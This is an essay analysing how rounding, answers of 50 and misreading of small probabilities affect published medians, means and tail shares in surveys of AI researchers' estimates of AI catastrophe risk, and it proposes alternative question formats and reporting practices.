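The mean is very sensitive to answers of 50. If one in ten researchers typed 50 and none of them meant it, the mean of the others was almost four points lower than the published figure. The median would probably stay at 5 in every row.

The 2024 median is much more fragile. In the pooled data, 51 percent answered at least 10 and 49 percent answered less. If more than 2 percent of all respondents had typed 50, dropping them would pull the median below 10. Spreading the 50s evenly over the scale instead would put only one in ten of them below 10, so the median would stay at 10 unless more than about 10 percent of respondents had typed 50. The choice between these two defensible treatments could therefore decide whether the reported 2024 median is 5 or 10.

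### Whether opinion shifted between 2023 and 2024

The median on the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent between October 2023 and December 2024. Portfolio reports tail shares for 2024 only for the three versions of the question pooled, while the 2023 paper reports them only for each version separately, so the published tail shares for the two years aren't directly comparable.

If we pool the 2023 figures for the three versions, weighting each by its number of answers, the mean is 16.6 percent and 47 percent of people answered 10 percent or above. Weighting the versions equally gives 16.7 and 46 percent, so the result hardly depends on how many people received each version in 2024.

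| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general version | 5 | 10 |
| Mean, general version | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| Mean, three versions pooled | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| Share answering at least 10, pooled | 47 | 51 |
| Share answering at least 25, pooled | not published | 26 |

In a like-for-like comparison, the mean rose by about a tenth and the share of answers at 10% or above rose by four or five percentage points. Neither came close to doubling. The rise in the share is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but the true rise could be anywhere from one to eight points.

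The rise of 2.1 points in the mean on the general version is less certain. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 points for the 2023 answers. If the 2024 answers varied as much, and half the respondents again received the general version, the rise is about twice its standard error, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

The published 2023 data give only limits on the share of people who answered 25 percent or more. The quartiles imply that this share was at most a quarter on the general and hundred-year versions of the question, and at least a quarter on the loss-of-control version. The pooled share was therefore probably no higher than about 26 percent, the 2024 figure, and may have been several points lower. The data are consistent with either no change or a modest rise from 2023 to 2024.

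The grouped-data median gives another estimate of the shift. In 2023, 53 percent of people given the general version answered less than 10, but we don't know how many answered 5. If between 10 and 25 percent answered 5, the grouped-data median was between 6.0 and 6.9. In 2024, it was about 7.8 if 51 percent of people given the general version answered 10 or above, as in the pooled data, and about 15 percent answered exactly 10. Under these assumptions, the typical belief rose by one or two points, while the ordinary median rose by five.

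Respondents switching from 5 to 10 can explain the change in the median but not in the mean. If 4 percent of respondents had switched, the mean would have risen by only 0.2 points. The remaining 1.9 points must come from larger changes in answers or from changes higher up the scale. There could have been more people with real fears, or more people who typed 50 because they had no idea. An extra 5 percent of respondents answering 50 instead of 5 would raise the mean by slightly more than two points. The 2024 summaries don't show which happened.

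#### Questions without a percent scale

The survey also includes questions with verbal options, which don't require a choice between 5 and 10. If alarm about AI had doubled, some of these answers should have changed a lot. In 2023, 70 percent of researchers thought society should prioritize AI safety research more, and Portfolio reports that 72 percent did in 2024. The share who considered AI-generated false information a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86 to 83 percent, and the share for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79 to 77 percent.

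When respondents were asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower rate in 2023 and 34 percent in 2024. The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 percent, the clearest sign of growing worry in these questions. The questions cover concern and policy, so they can't replace estimates of the probability of extinction, but the answers fit a small shift concentrated among a minority far better than a general doubling.

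The response rate was lower in 2024 than in 2023, so a difference of a few points could also come from who chose to take part.

#### A larger change that the median missed

The median can also stay the same while answers shift. On the five-outcome question, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes, the same as in 2016, and the median was 5 percent again in 2023. But Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

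The ten-point fall in the share is more than four times its standard error and about twice the size of the rise on the direct questions a year later. The grouped-data median would have shown this fall. It was between 6.5 and 7.1 in 2022, if 10 to 25 percent of people answered 5 that year, and about 4.5 in 2023. If a dozen more of the 559 people in 2022 had answered 10 instead of 5, the ordinary median would have fallen from 10 that year to 5 in 2023, and reporters could have written that researchers had become half as worried.

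Part of the fall may come from a change in who reached the question. In 2022, 73 percent of people who began the survey finished it, compared with 95 percent in 2023. The 2023 round also invited authors from four more venues, though Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

### Rounding compared with upward error near zero

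Except for answers of 50, everything so far assumes that a person's belief lies near the number they typed. If we read an answer of 5 as 2.5 to 7.5, the answer is at most twice the belief. But someone who believes the chance is 0.1 percent and types 5, because of misreading or doubt, has given an answer fifty times their belief. An interval of ordinary width around 5 doesn't include that belief, so neither the grouped-data median nor the bounds on tail shares account for it.

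We can see how much this matters by supposing that some people in the invented sample who gave low answers really believe 0.1 percent.

| People who really believe 0.1 percent | Median | Mean | Share at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 15.9 | 52 |
| Everyone who typed 5 | 10 | 15.0 | 52 |
| Half of those who typed 5 and half of those who typed 10 | 5 | 14.7 | 44 |
| Everyone who typed 5 or 10 | 1 | 13.4 | 36 |
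| Everyone who typed 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 36 |

In the last row, the median is a hundredth of the one that would be published, but the mean is less than three percentage points lower. The mean depends mostly on people who answered 20 or more, and exaggeration near zero doesn't affect their answers. A claim of high risk based on the mean therefore relies on about a third of the respondents, especially those who typed 50 or 75.

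In the second row, the median doesn't move even if every 5 is a gross exaggeration, but only because the median in this sample is 10. On the actual five-outcome question in 2023, the median was 5. There, 42 percent of respondents answered less than 5, and about 20 percent answered from 5 up to 10, nearly all of them presumably 5. If two in five of that 20 percent had really believed the chance was tiny, the median would have been below 5. More people gave high answers to the general question, so a larger share of the 5s would have to be exaggerations to bring its median below 5. If 20 percent of respondents answered 5 there too, that share would be about 17 of the 20 percentage points.

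The last two rows are extreme cases, because answers to the hundred-year version suggest that some researchers with tiny estimates do type them. Nobody has measured how many others with tiny estimates typed 5 instead.

#### The size of the error in the mean and the tail share

In Costello and Watts's formula, random misreading turns a true chance *p* into an average answer of (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, where *d* is the error rate. If we again assume an error rate of 5 percent for illustration, the 2023 mean of 16.2 percent on the general question would come from an average belief of 12.4 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the average belief would be 15.5 percent. The 5 percent error rate moves the survey mean by almost four points, while worst-case rounding moved the mean of the invented sample by about two.

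This correction barely changes the comparison between years. With the same 5 percent error rate in both rounds, the average belief would have been 12.4 percent in 2023 and 14.8 in 2024, a rise of 2.3 points before rounding instead of 2.1. A constant upward error mostly cancels when we subtract one year from another, but it distorts any estimate of how high the risk is. Heaping shifts the median by a few points at most, but it makes comparisons of medians between years or groups misleading.

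Misreading also inflates the share of respondents who answer 10 percent or more. Suppose again that people who see no danger each have 20 cases in mind and misread one in 20 on average. About 26 percent of them would misread two or more and so answer at least 10 percent. If everyone else believed the chance was 10 percent or more, the 47 percent published for 2023 would consist of 28 percent who held that belief and 19 percent who saw no danger but misread cases.

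Such mistakes almost never produce an answer of 25 percent or more, so they barely affect the share of researchers who gave one in 2024, which was 26 percent. But that share includes everyone who typed 50. If 10 percent of respondents typed 50 because they had no idea, the share who really believed the probability was at least 25 percent could be as low as 16 percent.

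## Other ways to ask, and what each costs

An analyst who has only the typed numbers has to guess how wide a range a 10 stands for and what the people who typed 50 meant. A survey could ask respondents for some of this information, but changing the question format can bias answers in new ways and makes the results harder to compare with earlier rounds.

### A printed scale instead of an empty field

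The simplest change would be to replace the empty field with a clickable line from 0 to 100. In the Dutch experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman found fewer 50s on such a line, even after they rounded the clicks to whole numbers. They also split the panel at the median score on an eleven-question test of numerical skill. AI researchers presumably resemble the upper half, where the line cut 0s from 12 to 5 percent of answers but 50s only from 10 to 7 percent. In the lower half, 50s fell from 15 to 10 percent. So the line would probably remove only a few of the 50s in a survey of AI researchers.

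The line may also shift the average answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman saw no systematic differences in the averages, but a pattern appears when we sort their eighteen questions by how likely people thought the event was. These are some of the average answers, in percent:

| Event | Empty field | Plain line |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the flu and dying, with a flu shot | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Heart disease within 5 years | 14.5 | 17.6 |
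| Getting the flu this winter, with a flu shot | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Getting the flu and recovering within 2 weeks, with a flu shot | 68.8 | 64.1 |

The line raised the average on all ten questions that averaged below 25 percent in the empty field, and on nine of them the increase was two to four points. It lowered the average on all four questions that were above 50 percent. This is possibly because people who aim near the end of the line and miss will mostly miss toward the middle, but the experiment did not test this.

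The mean answer to the general question about AI catastrophe rose by 2.1 points between 2023 and 2024. If AI Impacts had changed the answer format to a line between those rounds, the new format alone could have produced a rise that large.

The line ranked people somewhat better. Four months after the survey, the researchers asked 4,422 of the respondents whether they had since had a flu shot. People who had given themselves a higher chance of catching flu without a shot were more likely to have had one, with a correlation of 0.38 for answers on the line and 0.27 for answers in the empty field. But a correlation doesn't change if everyone's answer is too high by the same amount. In all three formats, people put their chance of catching flu and dying, even with a flu shot, at about 10 to 12 percent on average, though the true figure must be a small fraction of 1 percent. A line would help a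 study of which AI researchers worry more, but it would not correct overestimates of very small probabilities.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, let people give a range if a single number did not fit what they believed. They added questions to the 2016 round of the HRS for a random group of people who had never had a diagnosis of dementia, and analysed 1,255 sets of answers. The interview went like this:

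1. The interviewer asked for the percent chance that the person would develop dementia, on the usual scale from 0 to 100.
2. The interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or whether the person had been rounding or approximating.
3. Anyone who had rounded answered again without rounding, and could now give a range such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

People who gave a range straight away also counted as having an imprecise belief, as did most of those who said "don't know" because they felt unsure. The table shows the answers as percentages of each group.

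| Type of belief | Everyone | First said 0 | First said 50 | First said anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 35 | 73 | 28 | 27 |
| Rounded at first, then one precise number | 14 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Range | 47 | 16 | 48 | 54 |
| Not classified | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Almost half the sample had an imprecise belief. The median width of the ranges was 20 points, and one in ten was at least 80 points wide. A rounding rule that treats a 10 as anything from 5 to 15 allows a width of 10 points, but 305 of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range gave a range wider than that. Ranges would probably be narrower for an event people consider unlikely, because there is little room below an answer of 5. Still, these results suggest that rounding rules make many people look more certain than they are.

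The column for people who first said 50 shows that they gave ranges about as often as people who had started with some other number between 0 and 100, and the median width was again 20 points. If 50 were mainly a way to say "no idea", they should have given ranges more often, and wider ones. Only 2 percent of respondents gave a range of the full 100 points.

This seems to conflict with the HRS question about share prices, where most people who said 50 then said they were unsure. But an unsure person may still think the chance is between 40 and 60 percent, and the share-price follow-up could not record that. People also know something about dementia, such as whether a parent had it. For AI catastrophe, a range question would show how many of the 50s mean "40 to 60" and how many mean "0 to 100", which the present data cannot show.

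#### Whether the ranges measure uncertainty

People might give a range just because the interviewer offers one. To check this, Giustinelli and colleagues asked 578 people for the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, a decision that depends on dementia, and 42 percent had imprecise beliefs. The share fell to 25 percent when the same people supposed that they would never develop dementia, and to 17 percent when they supposed that they certainly would. Ranges became less common when the question removed the uncertainty about dementia, as they should if ranges express a lack of knowledge.

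Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, tested ranges on questions with known answers. Forty people, mostly from the University of Nottingham, answered by drawing an ellipse on a touchscreen scale, with a wider ellipse meaning less certainty. In one task they estimated how many marbles in each row of seven were blue, first with six hidden, then three, then none. The widths varied with the uncertainty as the researchers had expected. A small ellipse around the middle of a scale can also mean "even odds" and one across the whole scale "don't know", whereas a typed 50 could mean either.

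But the ranges were too narrow when they represented people's uncertainty. Earlier research had found the same overconfidence, and according to the peer-reviewed version of *Capturing richer information*, it tends to be worse when people give a range in one step than when they build it up in several. An AI researcher who writes "1 to 10 percent" may therefore be less certain than the range suggests. The experiment mainly shows that people understand how to use a range, because counting marbles is much easier than judging the future of humanity.

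#### What ranges cost

Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31 percent gave a range that didn't include their own number, and 15 percent missed it by more than ten points. Giustinelli and colleagues assume the second answer is the true belief because people had thought about it for longer, but the follow-up may also have made some people doubt an answer that was fine. Of the 78 people who volunteered a range first and then had to choose one number, 91 percent chose a number inside the range. Asking for the range first might therefore be better, although this group was small and people who volunteer a range may be unusual.

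The results are also harder to summarise. In the dementia study, first answers averaged about 31 percent. For people who gave a number and then a range, the range averaged 16 to 46 percent. If we combine them with the people who gave precise numbers, the average belief could be anywhere from about 23 to 35 percent. This range shows uncertainty that a single average leaves out, but few newspapers would report it.

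AI researchers may often answer with ranges. In the dementia study, people with more education were less likely to round a precise belief and more likely to have an imprecise one. If half the respondents to ESPAI gave ranges 20 points wide, we would know only that the mean lay somewhere in a 10-point range.

### Splitting the question

The insurance question suggests another remedy, asking separately about the cases that people are unsure of. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave of May and June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. They answered once for a world where AI progresses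 slowly up to 2030 and once for a world where it progresses rapidly. The table gives the median expert's answers in percent.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2050 | 1 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 | 10 |

The design separates disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it is, but it gives no overall probability unless respondents also say how likely each scenario is. Someone whose answers for 2100 were 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, and who thought slow progress had a 75 percent chance and rapid progress a 25 percent chance, would have an overall estimate of 4 percent.

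Splitting doesn't stop people from rounding. Except for the 0.08, every figure in the table is 1, 2, 5 or 10. The Institute's headline finding, that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, comes from comparing 5 with 1 and 10 with 2. If many experts gave exactly those numbers, a few different answers could change the ratio a lot.

The Institute used a more robust method for another result. It divided each respondent's estimate for AI by the same person's estimate for all causes, then took the median of these ratios. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed 67 percent of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI. If a person exaggerates every small chance by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. When the Institute changed the form of its earlier public survey, for example, AI's share of the total hardly changed.

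The ratio is less reliable if people add a fixed amount to every small chance, as random misreading would make them do. At an error rate of 5 percent, someone who believes in a 0.1 percent chance from AI and a 1 percent chance from all causes would answer about 5.1 percent and 5.9 percent. The ratio would be 86 percent, although this person's beliefs imply 10 percent.

### Odds and logarithmic scales

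A "1 in X" form and a logarithmic scale such as Woloshin's magnifier both let respondents give very small chances, but they may also push answers down, and the Institute's public survey could not separate the two effects. ESPAI already assigns different wordings at random, which can show that wording changes the answers but not which answer is closer to what researchers believe. For example, researchers in the 2024 round expected a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation of all occupations only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

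#### A trial with AI researchers

A trial that separates extra room from a downward push needs questions with known answers, and it needs to ask the same people twice. It could run inside the next round of ESPAI:

1. Assign each respondent at random to one of four forms of the general extinction question. Two forms ask for a percentage and two for odds. One of each pair includes a list of common and rare events with their chances, written in the same format as the answer.
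2. Ask everyone, on the same type of form, about two events that are not on the list and have a known frequency, one common and one rare.
3. Ask the same people again a month later. Half get the same form as before, which shows how much answers drift anyway. The other half switch between percentages and odds.
4. Show those who switched both of their answers, and ask which is closer to what they think.

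The two explanations predict different results.

| Result to look at | If odds only add room | If odds push answers down |
|---|---|---|
| People who typed 10 percent or more | They write about 1 in 10 or higher | Many write a much smaller chance |
| The common event | Same average in both formats | Lower average in odds |
| The rare event | Odds answers are near the true figure | Odds answers are below it |
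| People who answer in odds, then in percent | They type a small decimal | They type 1, 2 or 5 |

Odds could help some people and mislead others, for example by letting people who typed 0 or 1 give a finer answer while misleading people who typed 5. The trial would show this too, because it compares each person's answers on the two forms. It would also show whether the list has an effect without the odds, since one group answers in percentages with the list.

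The sample would be large enough. In 2024, 1,489 people answered some version of the direct question, so each of the four forms would get about 370. An analyst could compare odds with percentages by setting one half of the sample against the other, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points for a difference in shares. A difference of seven points or more would be clear, and an effect close in size to the one in the public survey would be obvious.

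Everyone in the trial would have to get the general version, so AI Impacts would lose a year of data on the other two. Only the 370 people given the present form could be compared with earlier rounds, and the standard error of their mean would be about 1.2 points, twice that of the general question in 2023. In its FAQ, AI Impacts mentions paying respondents 50 dollars each. At that rate, the second survey would cost about 74,000 dollars if all 1,489 people answered again. The people who come back may also differ from those who don't.

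A cheaper first step would be for AI Impacts to have a few dozen researchers talk aloud while they answer the extinction question, as it already does with people when it tests its survey questions. This could reveal whether a typed 5 comes from an estimate or from the thought "small, but not zero". The interviews would show which meanings occur but not how common each is.

### What to publish

Better reporting takes less work than any new question, and AI Impacts already does much of it. The individual answers from 2023 are public, the paper by Grace and colleagues charts the full distribution for one of the extinction questions, and in December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with new charts and open code. Anyone who can program can therefore calculate most of the figures estimated in earlier sections. A short table showing how many people gave each common round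 answer would help other readers.

Reports should also say whether a share includes people who gave exactly the threshold. When the 2023 results came out, AI Impacts posted on X that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". DailyAI, a trade news site, printed that post next to its own sentence, which correctly said "at least a 10% chance". In the invented sample, the two wordings gave shares 16 points apart. A threshold of 7.5 percent would avoid this problem.

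For 2024, Portfolio's article gives the median, the mean, and the shares of respondents who answered at least 10 percent and at least 25 percent. This is better than a median alone. The article doesn't give results that exclude answers of 50 percent, and neither do Grace and colleagues for 2023. The text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the 2026 wave gives medians for each group, some of them well below 1 percent, but no tail shares and no results without the 50s.

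Since some people do mean 50, the safest practice is to publish the median, mean and tail shares with and without the 50s. The gap shows how much the results depend on those answers. A follow-up question to everyone who types 50 would narrow the gap, and asking people to explain their answers seems to do little harm. In the Dutch experiment, half the sample had to explain some of their answers, and this changed the share of 50s by at most about one percentage point.

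The last item is the wording of the result. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, a reader describes how the Institute corrected its report after criticism. The panel had been asked what share of its members would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The report had presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress, and the Institute rewrote the sentence to match the question. ESPAI's figures need the same care, because a table of exact answers can't help readers if a headline leaves out "disempowerment".
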